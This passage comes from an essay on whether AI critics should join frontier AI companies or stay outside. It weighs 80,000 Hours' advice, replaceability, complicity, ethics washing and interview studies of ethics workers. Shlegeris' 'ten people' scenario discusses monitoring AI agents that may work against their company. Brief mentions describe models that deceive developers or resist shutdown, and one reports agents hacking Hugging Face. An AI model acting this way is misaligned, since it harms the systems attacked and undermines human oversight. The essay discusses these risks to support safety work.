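None of these studies can settle the question for AI governance, because think tanks and congressional offices employ too few people to show up in national data. Falling job numbers would also be hard to attribute to AI while the government is cutting staff for political reasons. AI's effect on applications is easier to see. As Khan points out, every applicant has access to the same models, so a competent policy memo no longer does much to set one apart. Experience that a model can't supply, such as interviewing officials or negotiating the wording of a bill,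 probably counts for more than it did a few years ago.

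## The case for working inside a company

A person who objects to what an AI company is doing can still have good reasons to work there. The best-known guide to the question is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours published in 2023 and revised heavily in August 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks some of its readers could do more good at a frontier company than anywhere else, but that some jobs there could be extremely harmful. The guide is about catastrophic risk, so it doesn't cover how much an insider could do about discrimination or surveillance.

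80,000 Hours discloses in its notes that it has an indirect tie to Anthropic. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic.

### Decisions and information

People inside a company decide when to train a model, how to test it and whether to release it, and they know things that outsiders don't. 80,000 Hours argues that safety researchers do better work when they have stronger models, more computing power and more information about the company's plans. Someone who writes the rules for releasing a model can talk to the engineers who built it and the managers who will have to follow the rules.

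Opponents of working inside accept much of this. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants safety-minded staff to quit and join groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. But in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) concedes that these companies have "vastly more information and resources than the public does".

One company's rules can also influence its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them. If so, the few people who drafted the policy affected three companies. But such policies are voluntary, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in an essay about joining Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open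 Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He also notes complaints that the company has quietly weakened some of its commitments.

80,000 Hours says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. Employees can complain, organise or resign, but it expects this will often make no difference or backfire. For example, someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. 80,000 Hours advises critics to spend almost all their working time doing their job well, because managers listen more to high performers. So being close to decisions is mainly useful to people whose job already gives them a role in making them.

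### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to escape human control. His January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside* describes a hypothetical company that talks about AI risk but, apart from ten employees, doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models will work against it. Shlegeris argues that these ten could substantially reduce the danger if they were thoughtful about it.

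The company is in a hurry and the ten have little influence, so they have to make it easier for managers to leave them alone than to fire them. Their safety measures must be cheap and hardly inconvenience other teams, or those teams will get the measures removed. For example, the ten might run software that checks what the company's AI agents have been doing on its internal systems. They could also collect evidence of dangerous behaviour to show managers. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing techniques in advance that a small team can use.

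Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal split would give the ten 1%. The argument for more is that some of what they want, such as monitoring, would be useful to the company for other reasons. One critic of the essay guessed they would get 0.3%, because managers would give less to work they didn't value, but thought the ten could still do useful research with that much.

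The more serious objection is that almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's work harder. Even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting it. Shlegeris accepts that at least some of the ten would need unusual determination and political skill. He also has a stake in the argument, because Redwood develops the kind of techniques the ten would use. He says scenarios like this are part of why Redwood chose that research.

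This argument is strongest for the companies that care least about safety. The first ten safety staff at such a company may introduce measures that nobody else would, while ten more at a company with a large safety team add much less. Shlegeris says the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic for this reason, and he usually advises people against leaving companies with very few safety staff. 80,000 Hours gives nearly the opposite advice, recommending companies that acknowledge the risks and already have teams working on them. A newcomer should probably follow 80,000 Hours, since an established team can train them. Working at a company with few safety staff suits people experienced enough to work without much support.

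### Career capital

80,000 Hours rates frontier companies among the best places to gain career capital, which is the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person in later work. It thinks career capital can matter more for people early in their careers than the good they do in the job itself, because junior staff have little influence and many years left to use what they learn.

Some people take this experience elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former company staff, especially those who still own shares.

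A harder question is whether to take a harmful job for the career capital. For *Anonymous advice*, the nonprofit 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable, and 11 replied. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by only about 0.017%, while a safety researcher who learned from the work might later do much more good.

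This calculation probably understates the harm. Frontier companies don't hire average conference authors, and a small share of the field's researchers build the most capable models. If 300 people did the work that mattered most (an invented figure), one more would add 0.33%, which is 20 times the estimate above. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule the argument out but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends finding another way to build the same skills.

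### Replaceability

If a critic turns down a job, the company will usually offer it to someone else, who may be less critical. Replaceability is the argument that the critic should therefore measure the effect of taking the job against what this next-best candidate would have done in it. In the invented figures below, positive points mean less risk from AI and negative points mean more.

| Job | Critic's effect | Next candidate's effect | Value of the critic taking it |
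|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | +10 | +6 | +4 |
| Making models more capable, at full effort | −10 | −8 | −2 |
| Making models more capable, but cautiously | −6 | −8 | +2 |

In the testing job, the critic adds only 4 points, because the next candidate would have achieved 6 anyway. The same subtraction makes harmful work look less bad. A critic who works at full effort to make models more capable does 10 points of harm but counts as responsible for only 2, because the replacement would have done 8. A cautious critic who does 6 points of harm appears to have done good. People could defend almost any harmful job this way, as long as they believed their replacement would be worse.

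80,000 Hours thinks it is a fairly weak defence of harmful work to say that someone else would do it anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and being better at harmful work means doing more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that companies are short of talented people, so a critic who joins may add to the total work done rather than just replace someone. Many people also think it is wrong to do harm even if someone else would have done it.

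A shortage of talent can reverse the result. If the company would otherwise have left the third job in the table empty, the cautious critic causes 6 points of harm and prevents none. Joining reduces expected harm only if the critic is more than 75% sure that the company would fill the job anyway. At 75%, the expected harm from staying away is 0.75 × 8, or 6 points, the same as from joining. For safety jobs, a shortage strengthens the case for joining. The critic who tests models adds 10 points if nobody else would have done it, and 80,000 Hours says that some jobs aimed at reducing risk are very hard to fill.

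The critic also has to count the job they would otherwise do. If they could add 5 points more than the next-best candidate at a government institute, the 4 points from testing models are not enough. This kind of comparison was a large part of Carlsmith's uncertainty about joining Anthropic. He expects that if he leaves, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere.

### "Someone else will build it"

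Companies use a similar argument about themselves. Joe Carlsmith's essay is useful here because he accepts much of the case against AI companies. According to Forethought's page *Joe Carlsmith*, he has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and wrote reports on power-seeking AI at Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write Claude's constitution, the document on the model's values. Amanda Askell leads that work.

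Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not currently let any company try to build superintelligence. In his view, the benefits of superintelligence don't justify the risk, so the only viable reason for a company to try is that someone else may build it anyway. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that one should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

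But every company can say this about its competitors, so the race is a collective action problem. One response is that a company should do what it wants the others to do, which is stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers seem determined to go ahead regardless, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't lead to theirs. This is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but it doesn't show that Anthropic makes the race safer by taking part. Carlsmith says he is less sure of that than he would like to be.

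Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on whether the company does good overall, because a person can do good work at a company that does harm. He wanted to work on the constitution specifically, and to see up close the kind of AI development he had been writing about for years. Some people doubt that such documents matter much for preventing a catastrophe, since writing a rule against taking over the world is much easier than building a model that obeys it. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight, but he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, and that many cases will fall between clear obedience and clear disobedience.

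Carlsmith showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He also had a personal stake in the decision to join, because his new job came with shares. In the comments, a reader asked why someone who would help shape the model's values should stand to lose money if safety required a delay. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could donate some of the money and partly for his own freedom and his family, but said he might give them up later.

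Other critics have stayed at Anthropic and voiced their concerns publicly. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models, resigned from the company in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

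Hubinger and Marks work directly on safety, so their staying fits 80,000 Hours' advice. In a TIME interview that Bengio quotes, Coxon gave a less flattering explanation for why other colleagues stay, describing an atmosphere "almost of resignation" in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can. They may be right that their work helps, but someone who reasons this way will never find a point at which to leave, because the race will still be happening however dangerous it becomes.

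### Conditions for taking a job

80,000 Hours therefore attaches conditions to its advice. It recommends jobs aimed at reducing risk, such as safety research, protecting models from theft, some governance research, and writing the company's safety policies. It generally advises against work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards very powerful AI. The group suggests that applicants judge a company by its spending and the deals it signs rather than by the opinions of its staff, who are likely to believe in it already. It also suggests checking that the job stays the same, because it has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles.

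After joining, employees should keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company, stay in touch with other people working on AI risk, and save enough money to quit. Savings also make the threat of leaving credible, which strengthens what Hirschman called voice, the attempt to change an organization from within.

Carlsmith made similar plans. He intends to live so that he would be comfortable quitting or seeing Anthropic's shares lose value. Before joining, he also agreed terms on public writing. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there, but he can write about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he couldn't write as much as he wants, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A junior lawyer with no public reputation would probably find it harder to negotiate such terms.

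The weakness of these conditions is that employees have to judge for themselves whether they still meet them, and the job may change their views. One person who gave 80,000 Hours anonymous advice wouldn't be surprised if someone joined a company to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk was overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that. A sensible precaution is to list reasons to quit before starting the job and give the list to a friend outside the company. Such a list is hard to write. Carlsmith, for example, thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, but he doesn't say in his essay what would show that the time had come.

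### Lawyers, policy analysts and social scientists

Much of this argument was made with engineers and technical researchers in mind, and only some of it applies to people from other fields. More computing power makes little difference to a lawyer. Being able to question decision-makers is much more useful, both to a lawyer and to a policy analyst drafting the company's rules. Social scientists may gain the most from inside information, because outsiders can't see most of a company's records of how people use its chatbot.

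An engineer can sometimes monitor a model without affecting other teams, but lawyers and policy staff mostly reduce risk by requiring something of their colleagues, such as a review before release or a second signature. Other teams at the careless company that Shlegeris describes would try to get rid of such requirements. Writing a model's constitution is a rare exception because it affects the model directly.

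80,000 Hours recommends avoiding many of the other jobs open to people without a computing degree unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. These include communications, marketing, fundraising, human resources, sales and most operations work, which mainly help the company grow. In *Anonymous advice*, one expert added that raising money or creating excitement about a company's models can greatly speed up AI while teaching few skills useful for safety work. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for some supporting jobs, such as helping a safety team coordinate with the rest of the company. It also supports some policy jobs, but warns of a conflict of interest when companies help write the rules for themselves and their competitors.

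Career capital is also a mixed benefit. A policy analyst who has seen how a company tests its models has knowledge that governments need. A lawyer learns as much but can use less of it afterwards because of duties to former clients.

Nobody has measured how replaceable these employees are. The next candidate for a legal or policy job is often well qualified, so the difference in skill may be small. A critic's views could still matter if the job involves discretion, such as deciding whether to tell a regulator about a worrying test result that the law doesn't clearly require the company to report. If the general counsel has already made that decision, the critic and the next candidate will probably write the same memo.

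### Which critics it can persuade

The case is most convincing for people who object to a particular practice. Someone who wants a chatbot to respond better to distressed teenagers can do a lot in a job that includes writing or testing those responses. They would do much less in sales, even if they worked closely with the company's leaders.

The case for working inside a company can persuade some people who object to the whole project, as Carlsmith's decision shows. But Carlsmith thinks research inside companies could help make AI safe, and he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. Someone who rejects both views has little reason to follow him. One expert in *Anonymous advice* also argued that working to make AI more capable weakens the message conscientious people would send by refusing such work together.

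People who object to the industry's power have the least reason to accept this argument. 80,000 Hours says a responsible company could do good by, among other things, lobbying governments for helpful measures and, if necessary, acquiring or merging with other AI projects to gain more control over what gets released. These critics would think a company that succeeded at this had made the problem worse, because it would have more power.

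## The case for staying outside

Two separate arguments lead people to refuse jobs at AI companies. The first is that large technology companies already control much of what anyone can find out about AI, and a critic who joins one may strengthen that control. The second is that safety work at a frontier company helps it build potentially catastrophic models sooner. People who accept one argument often reject the other, and they disagree about which employers are acceptable.

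### How companies shape research and criticism

Meredith Whittaker, now president of Signal, made the argument about power while she was at New York University. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) attributes the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to data and computing power held by a few companies, not to scientific breakthroughs. Researchers who want to study the most capable systems therefore need something from those companies, which gives the companies influence over what those researchers study and publish. This is a form of capture, the process by which people meant to check an industry come to serve its interests, and it can happen without bribery.

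The history of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fits this account fairly well. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built it from mostly old neural-network methods, more than a million labelled photographs and two graphics chips made for video games. Google hired all three within months. A university could afford two graphics chips, but no university can afford to train a frontier model today. Whittaker later wrote that academics must either pay full price for computing or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a company, through a joint appointment or a job. Salaries also draw researchers to companies. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, puts average pay for an American computer science professor at $113,000 a year, and total pay for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000.

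Whittaker compares this with the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. In her account, the military shaped what academics studied and punished dissenters. Shortly after the Cold War ended, the Army scientist Aldric Saucier criticised the Star Wars missile-defence programme, and the Army accused him of falsifying his credentials.

In 2020 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla searched the CVs of AI researchers at four leading universities for corporate funding. Of the 83 whose funding they could trace, 48 had received support from a large technology company. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's conclusions. But Whittaker's argument could hold even if few conclusions changed, because funding may also lead researchers to avoid certain questions, which is very hard to measure. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the idea of capture to research on human-computer interaction,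 where many social scientists work, but its contribution is theoretical.

Hiring a critic can help a company because it can cite the hire as evidence that it takes a problem seriously, and because the critic has to stop saying some things in public. In December 2020, Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and told some authors to strike a positive tone. A university sociologist could publish criticism of a Google system without the company's approval, but might never get to see the system.

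### Gebru's reasons for founding DAIR

Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 intending to change the system from within, according to *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* in Communications of the ACM. A year after Google dismissed her, she launched DAIR with $3.7 million from foundations. The Next Web quoted her as saying that the incentives in industry, and in the elite universities "so intertwined with these tech companies", did not allow the work she wanted to do.

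In *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), DAIR promised a place where researchers around the world could choose their own questions, starting from the communities they live in. One DAIR fellow, Raesetje Sefala, studied how segregated neighbourhoods in South Africa have changed since apartheid. Her main innovation was a way of building a dataset of images, and Gebru told Communications of the ACM that computer science journals and conferences rarely publish such work. Another fellow, Milagros Miceli, studied people who label data for AI systems. Those in Bulgaria were Syrian refugees who had to work in English, although most spoke Arabic.

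Neither project depended on seeing inside a frontier company, which partly answers the objection about access by showing that outsiders can study some important questions without it. But someone who wants to know how an unreleased model behaves still needs the company's permission. To deal with this, Gebru has proposed that the law require technology companies to prove their products harmless, and she compares them with makers of food, cars and medicine. She also thinks critics spend so long documenting harm that they have little time to imagine better technology. She wants to slow the companies down while investing in alternatives, and both would be hard for an employee of one of those companies to do.

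### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethics staff or statements to improve a company's reputation without changing its conduct. Some scholars also use the term for voluntary principles that companies promote to avoid binding laws, a tactic the researcher Ben Wagner described in 2018 as an escape from regulation.

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, to advise it on AI and write ethics guidelines. By Metzinger's count, only four were ethicists. He helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members, many of them from industry, objected to the phrase "red lines", and the group settled on "critical concerns". Metzinger publicly called the process ethics washing, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world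 at the time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is mixed evidence for his charge. It banned social scoring, so the weak guidelines didn't prevent a binding law, but it exempts military systems.

The accusation of ethics washing can become impossible to disprove if hiring ethicists counts as washing and firing them counts as silencing. A fairer test is whether the ethicists can delay a product or publish findings that embarrass the company. Rumman Chowdhury's team at Twitter did publish such findings, on the political slant of the timeline. Someone who accepts the argument about power would answer that Twitter could disband the team whenever it liked, and did so under a new owner.

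Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, warned in 2020 against the opposite mistake of dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it, which she called "ethics bashing." A philosopher can turn down a company job for fear of ethics washing and still think the company's ethical questions deserve careful work.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Frontier companies put most of their effort into making models more capable. People who oppose joining them because of the risk of catastrophe say that most of the companies' safety work either contributes to this effort or makes it look acceptable.

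Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want. It also turned unreliable text generators into chatbots that millions of people would pay for. Other safety research can have similar side effects. For instance, someone who works out how a model processes information may show colleagues how to run it more cheaply.

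In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) sets out this case fairly before rejecting its conclusion. Companies can't deploy a model until it behaves acceptably, so improving the behaviour of current models lets companies deploy them sooner, even if the same methods would fail on a superintelligence. This work may also prevent the smaller accidents that could frighten governments into stopping AI development.

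Bengio makes the more moderate claim that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that someone less responsible will otherwise build powerful AI first, because he thinks nobody is prepared to build it safely. He admits that he once played down colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing work he loved, and suspects that some company researchers now do the same. He is also recruiting for LawZero, so he would benefit if they took his advice.

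The claim that safety work makes scaling possible is weaker if companies are reckless enough to release a model whether or not it is safe, since the release then doesn't depend on safety staff. The claim is more convincing with a distinction between the safety that customers demand and the safety that prevents a catastrophe. A bank won't buy a chatbot that insults its clients, so the company must fix that first. The bank is much less likely to ask whether a later model would resist being shut down. Someone who makes the chatbot more polite may therefore speed the company up more than someone who tests whether it deceives its developers.

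This distinction counts against many lawyers and social scientists, because compliance, user research and content rules all tend to remove obstacles to a sale. Protecting a model from theft is harder to classify, because it protects the company's lead without making the model more capable.

The point about accidents looks weaker after the events of 2026. Benton describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Bengio soon briefed the UN Security Council on recent incidents. Company safety teams had not prevented the incidents, and the race continued despite these warnings.

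Opponents of joining also doubt that one more safety researcher would do much good, since no company has shown how to control a system far more intelligent than people. They may be right, but one more researcher probably wouldn't speed the company up much either.

### Complicity

All these arguments concern consequences, and a defender of working inside can answer many of them by arguing that someone else would take the job anyway. Halberstadt writes that if a careful person refuses a safety job, "there'll be someone just as good as you who will take it", and that this person won't care about existential risk.

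Other people think it is wrong to take part, no matter who would do the job instead. Benton says many safety researchers feel caught between these views. If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, but if they continue, they risk "participating in enormous harm themselves". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, starts from the presumption that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

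In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known example of this problem. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Adding up the consequences suggests that George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves.

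In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own contribution made a difference.

The replaceability argument does not answer this claim because it measures only the difference a person makes. According to the complicity view, a critic who does 10 points of harm has taken part in all 10, even if somebody else was willing to do 8. Subtracting the replacement's harm also gives a strange result when everyone does it, because each employee in a company of a hundred perfectly replaceable people could claim to have done no harm, however much harm the company does.

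A claim of complicity still requires showing that the company is doing something wrong. Many people at frontier companies would deny that it is, but some accept much of the criticism, as Joe Carlsmith did when he joined Anthropic. He could reply that purpose matters, and that joining to reduce the danger is different from joining to win the race. Kutz's account partly supports that reply because it bases complicity on what people intend to take part in, but a safety researcher usually also intends to help the company release its models.

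People who refuse also face the complaint that they care more about avoiding complicity than about saving lives. They can reply that a company couldn't operate if enough people refused. But this reply is another claim about consequences, and it depends on how many people are likely to join them.

### If the careful people leave

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, made the most detailed case against a general walkout. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies and their employees should stop even if their competitors continue. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the careful companies to be in the lead. Shortly before reaching superintelligence, they would pause together, use their lead for safety research with their most advanced models, and release a safer system just before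 the careless companies caught up. They would need good safety teams to do this, so he thinks telling those teams to quit is a mistake.

How strong this objection is depends on how much careful staff would help if the race continued. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. If the race continues, the chance of survival is 50% with careful staff inside the companies and 40% without them. If they stay, the overall chance is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54%. Resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 28% to do equally well, since 0.28 × 90% + 0.72 × 40% is also 54%. The table repeats this calculation with other invented figures:

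| Survival in a race if careful staff stay | Survival in a race if they leave | Chance of a pause needed to justify leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 28% |
| 50% | 48% | 14% |
| 5% | 4% | 11% |

People who expect a race to end in disaster almost regardless of who works at the companies can support resignations even if they think resigning helps only a little. Mowshowitz doubts that resignations would hurt Alexander's fallback plan at all. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that the fallback matters, but he tentatively expects moderate forms of stopping and speaking out to improve the chances of both.

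Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback plan itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He applies a version of the golden rule, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way. A rival company or country may have equally good reasons to consider itself the responsible one. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause involving governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The reply shows that he would rather not race, but it leaves open who decides which companies are safety-minded.

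The fallback plan also requires careful companies to stay careful. Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than most of its competitors, but The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that the company has removed a pledge to halt development if it can't control the risks. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and then Anthropic, thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger better but still wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly".

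Some people who oppose joining AI companies would accept those companies having no careful people on staff. One participant in the online discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?* would rather companies left near-ceremonial safety jobs empty and were "bluntly transparent" about their recklessness, but doesn't expect them to do this. Even if they did, it would help only if governments or the public then acted.

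Halberstadt argues that resigning influences employers and the public far more than never applying does. This is probably true, especially when several employees resign together. Coxon's departure made international news, while people who never apply get no coverage. But the influence of a later resignation is a weak reason to take a job one believes is wrong, because the employee contributes to the project until they leave.

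People who leave also lose access to information. Benton thinks a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public finding out. He wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments. Without these measures, outsiders rely largely on what the companies choose to show them.

### Jobs at companies that only use AI

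The two arguments give different advice about employers that don't build frontier models:

| Employer | Argument about power | Argument about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital that buys AI systems | Usually acceptable | Acceptable |
| Large advertising platform with modest AI models | Objectionable | Mostly acceptable |
| Supplier of chips to frontier companies | Objectionable if it dominates its market | Objectionable |
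| Small start-up trying to build superintelligence | Less objectionable while it stays small | Objectionable |

A lawyer who reviews a hospital's AI purchases does almost nothing to speed up frontier research, so someone worried about catastrophe can take the job without inconsistency. The hospital may pay a frontier company for its software, but it doesn't share the company's aim of building superintelligence, and shared aims matter on Kutz's account of complicity. A job persuading hospitals to buy as much frontier AI as possible would be harder to justify.

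A critic worried about corporate power has to look more closely at what the hospital buys. The AI Now Institute argues that large technology firms strengthen their position partly by locking customers into their products. The critic could reasonably take a job that involves choosing smaller suppliers, limiting suppliers' use of patients' data, or advising the hospital not to buy. The same critic might refuse to work for a large retailer that uses AI to monitor its warehouse staff, even if the software is too simple to raise fears of catastrophe. Ethics washing is possible at a bank or retailer too, so the critic should ask whether the job includes any power to stop a purchase.

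Critics of a particular practice have no general reason to avoid either kind of company. Someone who objects to biased hiring software could consistently work for a frontier company that doesn't sell any. They would have more trouble justifying a job at an ordinary retailer that uses such software, unless the job let them change or remove it.

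## Whether working inside changes the company or the critic

Critics who join an AI company hope to change it, and those who refuse often fear that working there would change them. Most research on what insiders achieve consists of interviews with ethics workers.

### What ethics workers can change

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Their main finding was decoupling, a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does or achieves. A company may publish a fairness principle that its product teams ignore. Or the teams may run every fairness test the principle calls for and then release the product unchanged, so following the policy protects nobody.

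Product launches caused much of the trouble. Colleagues were usually friendly, but they resisted recommendations that might delay a release. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would defend a team that was getting in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

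Companies also judged work by numbers that ethics workers couldn't easily supply. One doctoral student interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. To justify slowing the platform down, his team had to show that doing nothing would cost the company more money, and he never saw evidence strong enough to show that. He also had three bosses in three months because of reorganisations. Such changes probably hurt ethics workers more than most staff, since people with little formal authority depend on colleagues who know and trust them.

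Individuals therefore carried much of the risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. A few interviewees described a firmer process, in which every product began with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who didn't take part may have had worse experiences, or they may have been content and seen no reason to talk. Of six product managers at large companies who answered the researchers, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company, which suggests that ethics teams were at least easy to overlook.

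Much of the influence that ethics workers have comes from outside the company. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 ethics workers when these jobs were fairly new, and nearly all gave external pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data had persuaded companies to put someone in charge of ethics. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

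In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) found a similar pattern in 26 later interviews. Ethics workers could measure a problem fairly freely, but fixing it usually meant a dispute with the team that owned the product. One scientist recalled being told before a major launch that the team had three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

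The most effective way to win such a dispute was to point to a law. One interviewee said that a lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any executive. Ethics workers also got changes made by presenting a problem as poor product quality, or by waiting for a public crisis. One manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

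This is encouraging for lawyers who want to work inside a company, as long as a law covers the harm they care about. But some teams that moved to compliance work had less time for other concerns, such as giving users more control. Drawing on the legal scholar Ari Waldman's research on privacy, Ahlawat and colleagues also warn that company lawyers can weaken a vague law by deciding what compliance means. Courts may then accept the company's paperwork as proof that it has complied.

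*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest view, reviewing 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies describe developers who found bias by chance or discussed it informally. From about 2023, researchers more often found dedicated ethics posts, regular fairness tests, and documentation that counted towards some employees' performance targets.

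Training and support for responsible AI work have not kept up. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, this work had lower priority than other AI development, and start-ups struggled more than large companies. Designers, user researchers and policy staff were in especially short supply, and their jobs were often insecure. Ethics workers feared that their reviews would become box-ticking because they had so little time.

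The research describes jobs much better than it measures results. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. An interviewee can report that a company now tests for bias, but that doesn't show its products do less harm. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people judge corporate ethics work, though the findings are unflattering to companies.

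Deng and colleagues also found that most studies dealt with older kinds of machine learning, and they call for more research on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier companies have much larger safety teams than a typical retailer or bank, so their staff may have more influence. But these companies also compete at a faster pace, which could make it harder to delay a release.

The growth in ethics jobs does not show that insiders caused it. Deng and colleagues report that companies often created roles and rules because they expected regulation, even before any law took effect. Before crediting insiders with a change, it helps to ask what would probably have happened without them.

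### Project Maven and Google's weapons policy

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google became an early partner. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work in April 2018. About a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it also promised not to pursue many kinds of weapons and surveillance work, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

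Without the protest, Google would very likely have carried on with the contract. Its managers defended it at first, and no law required them to drop it. The contract was small at the time, so Google had less to lose by giving it up than by losing engineers.

The protest had much less effect on what the military did. Palantir, a data company, took over soon after Google left, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command now uses the system. Google's exit may have delayed Maven, but nobody has shown by how much. The protest achieved the aim of employees who wanted Google to stay out of drone targeting, at least for some years, but not of those who wanted nobody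 to build such a system.

Google removed its promise in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Employees protested again, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two campaigns. The percentages below are based on the total staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose workforce more than doubled between the two campaigns.

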